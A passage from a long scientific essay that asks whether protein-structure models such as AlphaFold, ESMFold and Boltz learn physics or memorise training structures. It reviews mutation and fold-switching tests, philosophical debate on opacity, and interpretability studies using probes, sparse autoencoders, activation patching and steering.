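The test used 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. Rankings by this score had an average correlation of 0.925 with rankings by true quality, where 1 is perfect agreement. A network built for ranking decoys reached 0.831, and Rosetta, a hand-designed energy function, reached 0.760. Yet without decoys or related sequences, AlphaFold 2's own predictions for these proteins had an average similarity of only 0.41 to the true structures, so it could score good structures that it couldn't find. The method also outperformed every entry in the CASP14 contest for ranking structures, which used newer proteins.

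In *Dissecting AlphaFold2's capabilities with limited sequence information*, Gut and Lemmin (2024) damaged correct structures and tested whether AlphaFold 2 could repair them without related sequences. Flattening structures onto a plane reduced their average similarity to the original to 0.49, and AlphaFold 2 raised it back to 0.86. When they flattened structures onto a line, AlphaFold 2 raised the similarity only to 0.44. It also added missing side chains to a correct backbone with a typical error of 0.91 ångströms, about the same as that of a program designed for the task. Gut and Lemmin concluded that AlphaFold 2 has learned an accurate energy function that seems to work best for local interactions.

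One of their results shows how an outside test can mislead. When they left out the first carbon atom of each side chain, AlphaFold 2 failed to preserve even the backbone it had received, and the similarity dropped to about 0.41. Leaving out that atom removes almost no physical information, because its position can be calculated from the backbone with a simple rule. But AlphaFold 2 reads distances in a supplied structure from those particular atoms, so without them it has no usable distances. The failure is therefore a result of the input format and provides very little evidence about what the model has learned about physics.

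### Proteins with two folds

A protein that switches between two folds is a harder test for an energy function, because both folds are real. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) examines 92 such proteins, most of them probably in AlphaFold's training data in both forms. It reports more than 280,000 structures predicted with several versions of AlphaFold 2 and with AlphaFold 3. Together, the methods found both folds for 32 of the proteins, and AlphaFold 3 alone did so for seven. For seven other proteins whose second fold was not in the training data, about 280,000 more attempts produced one success.

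AlphaFold 2 missed one of the two folds for 35 of the 56 proteins whose related sequences contain signs of both. Missing evidence therefore does not explain most of its failures to predict both folds.

The clearest sign of memorization came from RfaH, a bacterial protein whose tail is helical when the protein is inactive and a sheet when it is active. When produced on its own, the tail folds into a sheet. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 only the tail's sequence, with no related sequences and no recycling, and it predicted helices in all 25 attempts. Its training data probably included the structure of the whole inactive protein, with its helical tail.

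They also used Roney and Ovchinnikov's method to pick the more stable of each protein's two folds, and it was right half the time, no better than chance. This need not contradict the decoy results, because the tasks differ. A bad decoy is usually a poor structure for any protein, with parts that don't fit together well, whereas both folds of a switching protein are well packed and may differ only slightly in energy. AlphaFold 2 may have learned what a well-packed protein looks like without learning energies precisely enough to choose between two good structures.

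A correct prediction of a structure in the training data could come from memory or from general knowledge. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold-switched conformations* (Schafer and Porter, 2025) tests which is more likely, using eight proteins that switch between two folds. AlphaFold 2 predicts both folds with high confidence for seven of the eight. The comparison is with CFold, a network with the same architecture that other researchers had trained on a smaller set of structures. That set included both folds of one protein and one fold of each of the other seven. CFold found every fold that was in its training data. Of the seven folds that were not, it found one accurately and with high confidence after thousands of attempts, and none under a stricter standard of accuracy.

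This is better evidence than a correlation, because the two networks differ mainly in what they trained on. CFold might also have learned less in general because its training set was smaller. Schafer and Porter reply that AlphaFold 2's architecture does nearly as well with 10,000 structures as with 100,000, and CFold had more than 50,000. They admit that the decisive test would be to retrain AlphaFold 2 on everything except the missing folds, which would take a lot of computing. Newer models still tend to predict a single fold, according to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a 2026 review.

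### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 predict a protein's structure together with that of a ligand, a small molecule such as a drug that binds to it. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered proteins so that the ligand should no longer fit. Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. Positively charged residues in the protein's pocket hold ATP's negatively charged phosphate groups in place.

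The team changed all 11 residues that touch ATP and used AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 to predict the new structure. In another test, they kept the protein unchanged and replaced ATP's phosphates with positively charged groups. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often the ligand would stay in the pocket.

| Change | Simulated chance of staying bound | What the models predicted |
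|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | All four put ATP in the pocket |
| All 11 residues become glycine, which has almost no side chain | 0.42 | All four left ATP in place |
| All 11 become phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily | 0.00 | Two kept ATP inside the pocket, and two moved it but kept it close |
| Each becomes an amino acid with contrasting properties | 0.00 | All four kept ATP in the pocket |
| ATP's phosphates become groups with a total charge of +3 | 0.00 | AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out, and the other two hardly moved it |

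The glycine result is weaker evidence against the models because ATP also stays in the pocket much of the time in the simulations. The phenylalanine result is a much more serious failure, because eleven bulky rings fill the pocket and several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms.

Masters and colleagues then repeated the three protein changes on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. With each change, more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position. Even among predictions with confidence above 80, 42% to 52% kept the ligand in its original position, compared with 78% when the protein was unaltered.

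The models did respond to some changes. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, blocking the bonds that hold it in its pocket. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the glucose out, while Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. The team counts this in Chai-1's favour, but in their own simulations glucose with one methyl group stays bound 81% of the time and leaves only after the second is added, so Chai-1 seems to have moved it out too early.

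The inputs are part of the problem. Most of an altered protein's chain is unchanged, so a database search finds the same related proteins as before, and nearly all the evidence the network receives still describes a protein that binds ATP. But the inputs can't be the whole explanation, because *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports that ESMFold, which uses no alignment, similarly fails to respond to mutations. The overlapping atoms come from training. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that AlphaFold 3 and related models are trained with almost no penalty for physically impossible geometry.

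### How much success depends on similar training examples

Altered proteins are artificial, and drug companies care more about new ligands for natural proteins. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and a similar model, Protenix, on 2,600 complexes that became public after the models' training data ended. They compared each complex with its closest match in the training data, where a close match required a similar ligand in a similar position in a similar pocket. Each of the four models succeeded more often when the match was closer.

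The models usually found the right pocket, so most failures were in how they positioned the ligand inside it. They did better with kinds of ligand that appear many times in the training data, which suggests that a shortage of examples causes some of the memorisation. But Boltz-2, which was trained on two more years of data, did not seem to do any better on unfamiliar complexes. A version of Boltz-1 with added physical rules produced far fewer impossible structures, but its success depended just as much on similarity to the training data. Bad geometry and memorisation therefore seem to be separate faults.

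*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite. The team had measured hundreds of unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. For the 489 structures clear enough to use, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of the measured position. Boltz-2 did so for 53%, and DOCK3.7, a conventional program based on physical scoring, for 40%. AlphaFold 3's accuracy was not meaningfully related to how closely a ligand resembled any in its training data.

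The two studies measured similarity differently, which may account for much of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures, whereas Škrinjar and colleagues compared the pocket and the ligand's position in it. A ligand with a new chemical structure can bind in a familiar way in a familiar pocket, and up to 326 earlier Mac1 structures from the same project were public before the models' training cutoff. The Mac1 results are therefore good evidence that AlphaFold 3 does not need a closely related ligand in its training data, but they don't show that it could predict an unfamiliar way of binding.

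Mac1 sometimes changes shape to accommodate a ligand. AlphaFold 3 predicted this change in only four of 19 cases in which part of the backbone flips and in none of 20 in which a loop swings open. Kim and colleagues take this as further evidence that such models learn specific patterns of interaction rather than deeper physics.

Drug companies also want to know whether a molecule binds, and Boltz-2 has a separate module to estimate this. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* reports that Boltz-2 was as good as a computationally intensive physical calculation at picking out molecules that bind to one protein, but worse than conventional docking for another. Boltz-2 did better when the molecules that bind resembled ones in its training data. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) sampled the whole range of structures that Boltz-2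 can produce for a complex. He found physically realistic changes of shape, but also a bias towards crystal-like structures close to the training data, and concluded that Boltz-2 has both learned physics and memorised training data.

### Why outputs cannot decide between the two views

Whether a network has learned physics or memorised structures is a separate question from whether anyone can decompose what it has learned, so evidence of either does not show whether its opacity is inherent or temporary. People know what the numbers stand for both in a simulation of every atom in a protein, which follows physics, and in a table of known structures, which is pure memory. A network could contain either one in a form that nobody can read.

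A network that relies on thousands of remembered structures may still have a short description, because biologists already have those structures in a public databank. Memorisation therefore may not support the no-shortcut reading of opacity. If AlphaFold 3 places a ligand by finding the most similar complex in its training data and copying the position, for example, anyone with access to the databank could use that rule to predict what AlphaFold 3 will do. Researchers could test the rule by comparing its predictions with the network's outputs, including the wrong ones. Škrinjar and colleagues came close to this, but they compared the outputs with the true structures, which shows when the models succeed but not whether a copying rule reproduces their answers.

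Even a rule that matched every output might not describe how the network works. For example, two programs can sort any list of names into the same order even though one swaps neighbouring names and the other repeatedly splits the list in half. Someone who saw only the sorted lists could not tell which program produced them. Psychologists get some extra information from how long people take to answer, but AlphaFold 2 performs the same number of steps on easy and hard proteins of the same length.

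Outside tests can still rule out some explanations. For example, AlphaFold 3 keeps ATP in a pocket that has lost its positive residues, which is evidence against the idea that it places ligands mainly by working out the attraction between charges. The network may still have information about charge, though. Researchers have found such information in the internal states of ESMFold, another folding model, and a network could represent a property but use it only for some tasks.

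### Zakharova's trilemma

If outside tests can't show how a model works, it is natural to ask what they do entitle scientists to believe. Zakharova approaches this in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* through three claims that each seem plausible but can't all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has confirmed is scientific knowledge only if it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are scientific knowledge themselves.
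3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, that is, out of every human's reach.

Nobody has confirmed most of AlphaFold's predictions, and they don't follow from any theory people have. If these unconfirmed predictions are knowledge, by the second claim they must follow from some principle inside AlphaFold that is also scientific knowledge. But no human knows that principle, which contradicts the third claim.

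Zakharova defends the first claim by noting that biologists build on structures from AlphaFold's database without checking each one. She compares this to astronomers having good reason to believe in Neptune before anyone saw it. For the second claim, she argues that a good track record is not enough for knowledge. Someone who knows that only one lottery ticket in a million wins still doesn't know that their own ticket will lose. Similarly, if a guru reliably predicted which discoveries would win Nobel Prizes, nobody would call the predictions scientific knowledge.

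Zakharova therefore rejects the third claim, drawing on Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge belongs to science as an institution. On Bird's account, a result in a library book can be known to science even if no living person has it in mind. The result must be something one could state as a proposition, come from a process that filters out errors, and feed into further research or decisions. Zakharova thinks AlphaFold's hidden principle meets all three conditions. Bird's examples involve things people could read, but she argues that this is incidental because what matters is the role the knowledge plays.

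Her solution depends on such a principle existing. She grants this for the sake of argument and leaves open whether AlphaFold relies on shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold. The outside tests make this a serious gap, because when AlphaFold 2 predicts a helical tail for RfaH that it has memorised, it isn't using a principle of folding. She also suggests that AlphaFold may confirm its predictions internally by repeatedly testing and revising them. But recycling predictions through the model adds no new measurements, and Masters and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 can assign high confidence to physically impossible structures.

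Bird's first condition is awkward for her too. If people could state AlphaFold's principle in a proposition of reasonable length, they would have a way to access it after all. But if the only accurate statement is as long as the network's list of weights, it is hard to see how that statement differs from the network itself, which biologists already have.

It seems easier to give up the second claim. People who used Regnault's thermometers had no adequate theory of heat, but they surely knew the temperature of a room, because the instruments had proved reliable under similar conditions. Zakharova considers a weaker version of the second claim that would allow this. In that version, a prediction can also count as knowledge if a method that filters out errors produces it from enough data. She objects that this only restates that AlphaFold is reliable and doesn't explain how its predictions relate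 to any underlying principle. That is true, but a person can know a protein's structure without knowing why it has that structure. The lottery comparison is also weaker than it looks, because laboratories can check how often predictions for residues with a given confidence score are right. These checks support AlphaFold's predictions for ordinary natural proteins, but give much less support to those for fold-switching proteins or altered binding sites.

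### Discovery, evidence and explanation

Duede holds that opacity matters much less when researchers use a network only to find ideas to investigate. One of his cases comes from mathematics. Researchers at DeepMind trained a network to predict one property of a knot from a list of others, and it did far better than chance, which suggested a previously unknown connection between the properties. They then measured which inputs affected the prediction most, and mathematicians used these to guess a formula. Their first guess was wrong, but they proved a corrected version. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so the network's opacity can't weaken it.

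When a biologist uses AlphaFold to choose an experiment, the experiment will support or refute the idea independently of the model. But laboratories will never check most of AlphaFold's published predictions, and researchers will use many of these as evidence, not just as suggestions.

Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), accepts that networks can provide more than suggestions. She argues that our understanding of the world through a model is usually limited by what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, rather than by the model being a black box. This uncertainty is low for a network that classifies skin lesions, since dermatologists already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to disease. It is high for a network meant to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs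 of their faces, even if its predictions are often correct.

On this view, outside tests are valuable because they measure link uncertainty separately for each use of a model. For the shape of an ordinary protein, the link is supported by AlphaFold 2's results at CASP14 and by the known connection between contacts and correlated mutations. For folding pathways, Outeiral and colleagues found almost no link. For the position of a ligand, the link is good when the training data contain something similar and doubtful otherwise. A biologist can use these findings without knowing what happens inside the network. But the tests can miss a dependence, because a network may rely on something in its inputs that nobody has thought to vary.

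Low link uncertainty may also not be enough for an explanation. In *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025), Beisbart argues that prediction alone falls short of explanatory understanding. In the case of CDK2, a biochemist who explains that positive residues hold ATP's negative phosphates in place can work out what removing those residues or reversing the ligand's charge should do. AlphaFold 3 predicts ATP's position in the natural protein to within 0.2 ångströms, but she can't tell from that position alone which residues matter. When Masters and colleagues used the models to find out by changing the residues, the predictions were often wrong.

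A better model might answer every such question correctly. She could then learn what ATP's position depends on by trying one change after another, much as she would in a laboratory. But she would still have to find the pattern in the results herself.

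## What has been read from the internal states of folding models

A biochemist with a copy of the model can also look for the pattern in its internal states. These are lists of numbers, so she first has to translate them into something she can read, such as a protein structure. AlphaFold 2's designers did this in the 2021 paper that introduced the program.

### AlphaFold 2's intermediate structures

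Jumper, Evans and colleagues kept the trained trunk fixed and trained a separate structure module for each of its 48 blocks to turn the state after that block into coordinates. The trunk runs four times with recycling, so they got 192 structures (4 × 48) for each protein. After the first few blocks, the structures changed smoothly and mostly improved. For LmrP, a bacterial transport protein, the final fold appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, pieces of the structure kept rearranging for many blocks before settling.

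These structures show that AlphaFold 2's prediction takes shape gradually. Explaining the prediction also requires knowing the rules that turn each structure into the next, and nobody knows those rules.

The decoding also adds its own uncertainty, because each structure module is a trained network that outputs a shape whatever it receives. If the shape improves between blocks 10 and 11, block 11 may have computed something new or only rewritten earlier information in a form the module can use.

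### Probes

A probe is a much simpler decoder for a single property. A typical one computes

p = w · x + b,

where x is an internal state, and the researcher fits the weights w and the number b to examples with known answers. A high p means that the property is probably present. Measuring a state along ESMFold's charge direction is a probe of this kind. Researchers test a probe on proteins that they did not use for fitting, and often report a score called AUROC. This is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher p than a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

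A probe only adds up weighted numbers from the model's internal state, so if it succeeds, the state already contained some relevant information in an accessible form. That information may not be what the researcher had in mind. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked in ESMFold for features that mark glycosylation sites, where a cell attaches a sugar to a protein. In the common type they studied, the sugar always attaches to the amino acid asparagine. Their best detector scored 0.950, but its score fell to 0.563 when they compared only residues of the same kind, which showed that it had mostly been detecting asparagine.

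A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues tried to predict the distance between two residues from the states of ESM-2, the language model that supplies ESMFold's input, and their probe did worse than always guessing the average distance. But ESMFold's trunk computes distances from those same states, so the failure shows only that this kind of probe could not extract them.

Even a correct reading does not show that the network uses the information. Each block of a folding trunk adds its revisions to the state it receives, so a property of the input can persist to the last block without affecting the prediction. To find out whether a property matters, researchers have to change the state and see what happens to the output. Lu and colleagues copied states from the model's run on one protein into its run on another, and *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion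 boundary* (2026) describes pushing states along a chosen direction.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary of features from the states, and it can separate features that a network stores in superposition if few are active at once. The version that most of the protein studies here use, called TopK, computes

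c = TopKₖ(ReLU(x·W_enc + b_enc)),

x̂ = c·W_dec + b_dec.

The encoder, W_enc and b_enc, gives each feature in the dictionary a score for the state x. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The resulting code, c, has one entry for each feature, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each active feature's score by that feature's direction, which is a row of W_dec, and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts W_enc, b_enc and W_dec to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small.

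Suppose a state is (0.9, 1.1), the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and k = 1. If the encoder uses the same directions and the constants are zero, the scores are 0.9, 1.1 and 1.41. Since k = 1, the encoder keeps only the largest score, and the decoder gives 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (1, 1). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, about 1% of the state's squared length. Over many states, researchers report the explained variance, the share of the variation that the approximations capture.

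Gujral, who has applied the method to protein language models, says in MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* that "you aren't training it to be interpretable", but that forcing the code to be very sparse tends to make it interpretable.

Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, which affects the features they find. Biohub, a research organisation, has published dictionaries for its protein language model ESMC. Its guide to them, *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, explains that a small dictionary may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Both can be accurate, so a dictionary is one possible description of the model's internal states, and its features need not be the parts the network uses to compute.

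### Features in protein language models

Much of this work concerns protein language models such as ESM-2. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) found up to 2,548 interpretable features in each layer of ESM-2, which correlated with up to 143 known biological concepts, such as binding sites. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that such models combine generic features with features specific to one family of proteins. Some features that helped predict a protein's properties had no known function, and the team suggested that these might reflect unknown mechanisms. The team included AlQuraishi, who also co-wrote the 2021 review that set out the optimistic position on matching a network's mathematical objects with physical ones.

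Biohub (2026) trained ESMC on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Its main dictionary has 16,384 features, and an AI agent wrote a description of each. According to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, one feature marks the "nucleophilic elbow", a motif that positions the reactive atom in certain enzymes. It is active there in 75 of 99 such enzymes, which have 25 different overall folds. This motif evolved independently many times, so the feature can't simply be marking one family of related sequences.

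The published list, *ESMC SAE Features*, describes feature 7 as marking one exposed position in the seven-residue repeat of coiled coils, which are helices wound around each other. Feature 9 is less specific. It is most active in the repeats of collagen, but it also marks helices that cross cell membranes and stretches rich in proline and glycine. The description does not show whether these share a property that biologists have not named or the autoencoder has merged several unrelated ones.

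Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) came closer to interpreting a folding model in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the version of ESM-2 that ESMFold uses and related the features to ESMFold's predictions. They left ESMFold's folding trunk for later work.

### A dictionary for ESMFold's trunk

Liu and colleagues trained dictionaries on five of the trunk's 48 blocks, evenly spaced from the first to the last. For the sequence representation, each dictionary had 8,192 features, of which 16 could be active at a time. The values of those 16 features, together with a record of which features were active, explained 86% to 90% of the variance in the original 1,024 numbers.

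For the pair representation, the dictionaries had 4,096 features and each vector had 128 numbers. Liu and colleagues do not report the explained variance for these dictionaries, but they do test how well a probe predicts distances. In the last block, the probe accounted for 69% of the variation in distance using the dictionary's features and 67% using the original vectors. The features therefore keep the distance information that a simple probe can read, but they may lose other information.

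Liu and colleagues then measured what the trunk adds to the language model by training one set of probes on ESM-2's final states and another on those states plus the trunk's features.

| Property | AUROC from ESM-2 alone | With the trunk's features |
|---|---|---|
| Two residues are in contact | 0.636 | 0.954 |
| A pairing between two strands continues | 0.644 | 0.853 |
| Two paired strands run in the same direction | 0.873 | 0.959 |
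| A residue lies in an enzyme's active site | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| A residue is buried inside the protein | 0.827 | 0.827 |

Shuffling the trunk's features among the examples changed scores by up to 0.010, so the last two rows show no real gain. The trunk's features help with relations between residues but hardly at all with single residues. The result for strand direction is especially useful because a probe can't infer direction from closeness alone. The average distance between the two residues in a pair is the same to within 0.05 ångströms whether their strands run the same way or opposite ways.

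Some of this was to be expected, because ESMFold's designers trained it partly by penalising errors in distances read directly from the trunk's final pair vectors. Training therefore pushed the network towards distance, a quantity people already have a name for. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the features already accounted for 64% of the variation in distance at the 25th block, where no such penalty applied directly.

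### Labelling the features

Liu and colleagues used a language model to name the features. For each feature of the sequence representation, they gave the model the residues where the feature was most active and facts about those residues' surroundings, such as whether they lay in a helix. For each pair feature, they gave it statistics such as the typical distance between the two residues. The model assigned a category and a label of two to five words to each of 8,567 features. Among the pair features categorized as either geometry or sequence, 91% were about geometry and 9% about sequence. In the sequence representation, 57% were about geometry and 43% about sequence.

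To check the labels, the team grouped pair features by label and trained a probe on each group. Features with strand labels scored 0.938 at detecting paired strands and 0.839 at detecting contacts within a helix. Features with helix labels scored 0.737 and 0.989 on the same two tasks, and random groups of the same size scored about 0.67 on both. The labels are informative, although each group also contains information about the other pattern.

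This is weaker evidence against the no-concept reading than it may seem. A language model naming a feature in a few words will tend to produce the nearest familiar concept, even if it fits loosely. The instructions for pair features allowed an answer of no consistent pattern, but gave no way to describe a consistent pattern that has no name. The labels also don't explain much. "Long-range ~10 Å proximity" describes which pairs a feature marks, but not how the trunk computed that they were close.

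### Tracing links between features

To get from states to something like steps, Liu and colleagues measured how much each feature in one block contributes to features in a later block. If cᵢ is the earlier feature's value and c′ⱼ is the later one's, the strength of the link is

Eᵢⱼ = cᵢ ∫₀¹ [∂c′ⱼ/∂cᵢ at αc] dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the earlier features rise together from zero to their actual values. At each point, the derivative measures how much a small change in feature i would change feature j. The method averages these derivatives and multiplies the average by feature i's actual value.

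Such links can hide how features combine. Suppose a later feature is the product of two earlier ones with values 2 and 3, so its value is 6. The method assigns 3 of that to each, although neither has any effect without the other. Such products may be common in folding models, because the trunk multiplies the vectors of two residues when it updates the pair representation.

The team tested its links by switching off the earlier feature in each link while ESMFold was running. As a control, it made a change of the same size that pointed equally strongly towards the later feature. In the sequence representation, switching off the earlier feature changed the later one 1.42 times as much as the control on average, and had the larger effect in 62% of cases. In the pair representation, the figures were 1.64 times and 88%. The links are therefore real on average, but many individual links in the sequence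 representation had no more effect than the control.

Liu and colleagues then used automatic rules to check the links against known biochemistry. A link passed if the labels at its two ends matched an accepted relation, such as the tendency of leucine to end up inside the protein. About 73% of roughly 1,760 links passed. This figure is hard to judge because they do not report how often links between randomly chosen features would pass. Some rules are very lenient. For example, a sequence feature in the "contact" category counts as related to all four definite kinds of pair geometry, so its links to them can never fail.

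### What an unsupported link could mean

The other 27% of links could be artefacts of the method, errors in the model, or signs of something biologists have no word for.

Some of the rejections are clearly artefacts. The rules reject every link from a loop or a turn to a contact between distant parts of the chain, because the table of accepted relations has no entry for it. Yet loops that lie far apart along the chain often meet in real proteins, as they do in the binding sites of antibodies. Liu and colleagues agree that such rejections reflect gaps in their rules.

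Random noise is a less likely explanation for most of the rest. Noise should mainly produce weak links, so giving strong links more weight should raise the share that the rules support. But this weighting lowers the share from 63% to 46% for links from the pair representation to the sequence representation, and from 75% to 66% for links in the opposite direction.

Other links may show ESMFold making chemical mistakes. In one, a feature for contacts within a helix contributes to a feature for valine, an amino acid that tends to disfavour helices. This link could be correct, since many helices contain valine. In another, a feature for glycine and histidine contributes to one for disulfide bonds, which form only between cysteines. Folding models make chemical mistakes in outside tests, so a faithful account of such a model should include some links that biochemists reject. Researchers could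 check for these mistakes by testing whether a suspicious link is stronger in proteins whose structures ESMFold gets wrong.

The possibility of content without a name is the most relevant to the no-concept reading, and it needs the most evidence. A feature may lack a name only because nobody has collected the data that would identify it. *PairSAE* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to the pair representations of co-folding models, leaves the features that respond to ligands unnamed because the team had no ligand annotations. A better candidate would affect predictions, fit no known concept after a thorough search, and predict a laboratory measurement that biologists can't otherwise explain. Even then, biologists could study when the feature is active and name it, as physicists did with entropy. Gujral expects something like this from more powerful models, and says that "you could learn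 more biology than you already know" by looking inside them.

### AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and AlphaFold 2

The study *bish-bash-fold* describes sparse autoencoders trained on the diffusion modules that produce the coordinates in AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2. The team reduced the alignment or the sequence in the input and sorted features by how they responded. Some features depended on the alignment, some were inactive when it was present, some depended on the sequence, and others reflected the model's prior. AlphaFold 3 was less sensitive than Boltz-2 to the loss of input.

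The team also used the features to predict whether artificial proteins would work in the laboratory, for example whether cells could produce them and whether they would dissolve. Probes on the features predicted this better than pLDDT, the model's confidence score, so the internal states contain useful information that the score leaves out.

*Looking inside AlphaFold's black box* (Clore, Thole and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for proteins that switch between two folds, AlphaFold's choice between the folds can sometimes be reduced to a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold. This is good evidence against the no-shortcut reading for that choice in those proteins, but choosing between two known folds is far easier to summarise than placing every atom.

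In *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, Mehta (2026) altered AlphaFold 2's weights to find out what they encode. In the main experiment, Mehta multiplied the weights in the first blocks of the trunk by 0.75, blurred them slightly with their neighbours, and predicted the structure of ubiquitin, a small, well-studied protein. With 20 of the 48 blocks changed, the prediction was still within 0.85 ångströms of the measured structure. The error rose to 3.9 ångströms with 30 blocks changed and 23 with 34, then fell to between 3 and 5 with nearly all the blocks changed. As the predicted structure came apart, its contacts broke in the order established by folding experiments, whereas random changes of the same size broke the chain into fragments.

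Mehta concludes that the weights encode more about a protein's possible shapes than a normal prediction shows. The contact order is suggestive, but it comes from one protein, and the contacts that persist longest may be those for which AlphaFold 2 has the most evidence. For KaiB, a protein with two folds, the method never recovered the missing fold. For α-synuclein, which has no fixed shape, five separately trained versions of AlphaFold 2 gave five different results.

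One of Mehta's results suggests that it may be hard to explain the blocks one at a time. Weakening the first three blocks produced an error of 17.2 ångströms, but weakening the first two or the first four caused no comparable error. Mehta's tentative explanation is that the fourth block, at full strength, can't correctly process the altered state it receives from the first three. If so, what a block does depends heavily on its neighbours, and explaining it in isolation would miss that.

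### What the remainder implies for each view

Liu and colleagues also trained dictionaries with more active features. Their measurements allow a partial test of the no-shortcut reading, on which no short description is accurate. These are the results for the sequence representation at the 25th block:

| Active features per state | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 16 | 10.7% |
| 32 | 7.2% |
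| 64 | 4.1% |
| 128 | 1.9% |

Accuracy is already high with 16 active features, and the remainder shrinks steadily as the number grows. With 128, an eighth of the state's 1,024 numbers, almost nothing is left. This supports the temporary-gap view as far as the states are concerned. However, codes with more active features are harder to interpret, which is why Liu and colleagues chose 16.

The 8,567 labels describe the model's states but not yet its computation. They come to at most about 43,000 words, which would fit in a textbook, but nobody could predict a structure from them. The directions of the labelled features take another six million numbers to specify, and these cover only five blocks. Researchers would still need the rules by which each block turns one set of features into the next, and the links give only a rough outline of those rules. The rules may have no form that is both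 short and accurate.

Defenders of the inherent-opacity view can also point out that the small part of a state left unexplained may matter a great deal. In Mehta's experiments, the blurring made up less than 1% of the total change to the weights, yet at one setting it raised the largest error from 4.6 to 6.1 ångströms. The 2% or 10% of a state's variation that a reconstruction misses could contain details that the trunk needs, or it could be noise that doesn't affect later blocks. Explained variance can't distinguish these cases. A more direct test would be to replace the states with their reconstructions while the model runs and see whether it still predicts the same structure.

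## Experiments that change the internal states of folding models

Researchers have used activation patching on folding models, which replaces internal states with states from another protein instead of an autoencoder's reconstructions. They run the model on a donor protein, save some of the model's internal states, and substitute them for the corresponding states while the model runs on a target protein. If the prediction for the target comes to resemble the donor, the saved states contained information that later blocks used.

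Steering changes a state by calculation, without a donor. The researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction v to the state s:

s′ = s + αv

Since v has length one, the push raises the state's reading along v from s·v to s·v + α. With α = 2, a reading of 0.3 for charge becomes 2.3. Readings along perpendicular directions stay the same, but the reading for any feature whose direction overlaps with v also changes. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.2, that reading rises by 0.4. A convincing steering experiment therefore also needs pushes in random directions, to show that the effect comes from v and not from disturbing the state in general. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* gives an early example, in which steering changed how much of a protein ESMFold predicted to be exposed to water, although the sequence stayed the same.

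### Turning helices into hairpins

The most extensive experiments of this kind began in February 2026, when *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) traced how ESMFold folds a beta hairpin. By August, Lu and colleagues had extended the work to OpenFold and Boltz-1 and retitled it *Two Stages of Folding*.

The researchers chose 200 target proteins, half of them helical and half containing hairpins, and collected about 130,000 donor regions. In the main experiment, the target has two helices joined by a short loop, and the donor has a hairpin. The researchers aligned the two loops and replaced the target's internal states in that region with the donor's, in both the sequence and pair representations, in every block of the trunk. Roughly 40% of about 10,000 such patches produced the donor's hairpin in the target's predicted structure.

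A prediction counted as having a hairpin if it contained two strands of at least two residues each, joined by a loop of at most five. This test was lenient, but none of 2,000 unpatched predictions passed it, so the hairpins came from the patches.

Substituting the donor's amino acids into the target's sequence worked less often than patching the trunk, even though ESMFold normally receives only the sequence. This is probably because the donor's saved states also reflect the rest of the donor protein. A patch can therefore supply a partly computed result, and its success does not show that the trunk could have predicted the hairpin from the region's amino acids alone.

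To find out when each representation matters, Lu and colleagues patched one representation in one block at a time. These are the highest success rates in the first twelve and last twelve blocks:

| Model | Sequence patch, early | Sequence patch, late | Pair patch, early | Pair patch, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | 40% | 0% | 0.2% | 25% |
| OpenFold | 40% | 0% | 0.2% | 34% |
| Boltz-1 | 9% | 0% | 30% | 35% |

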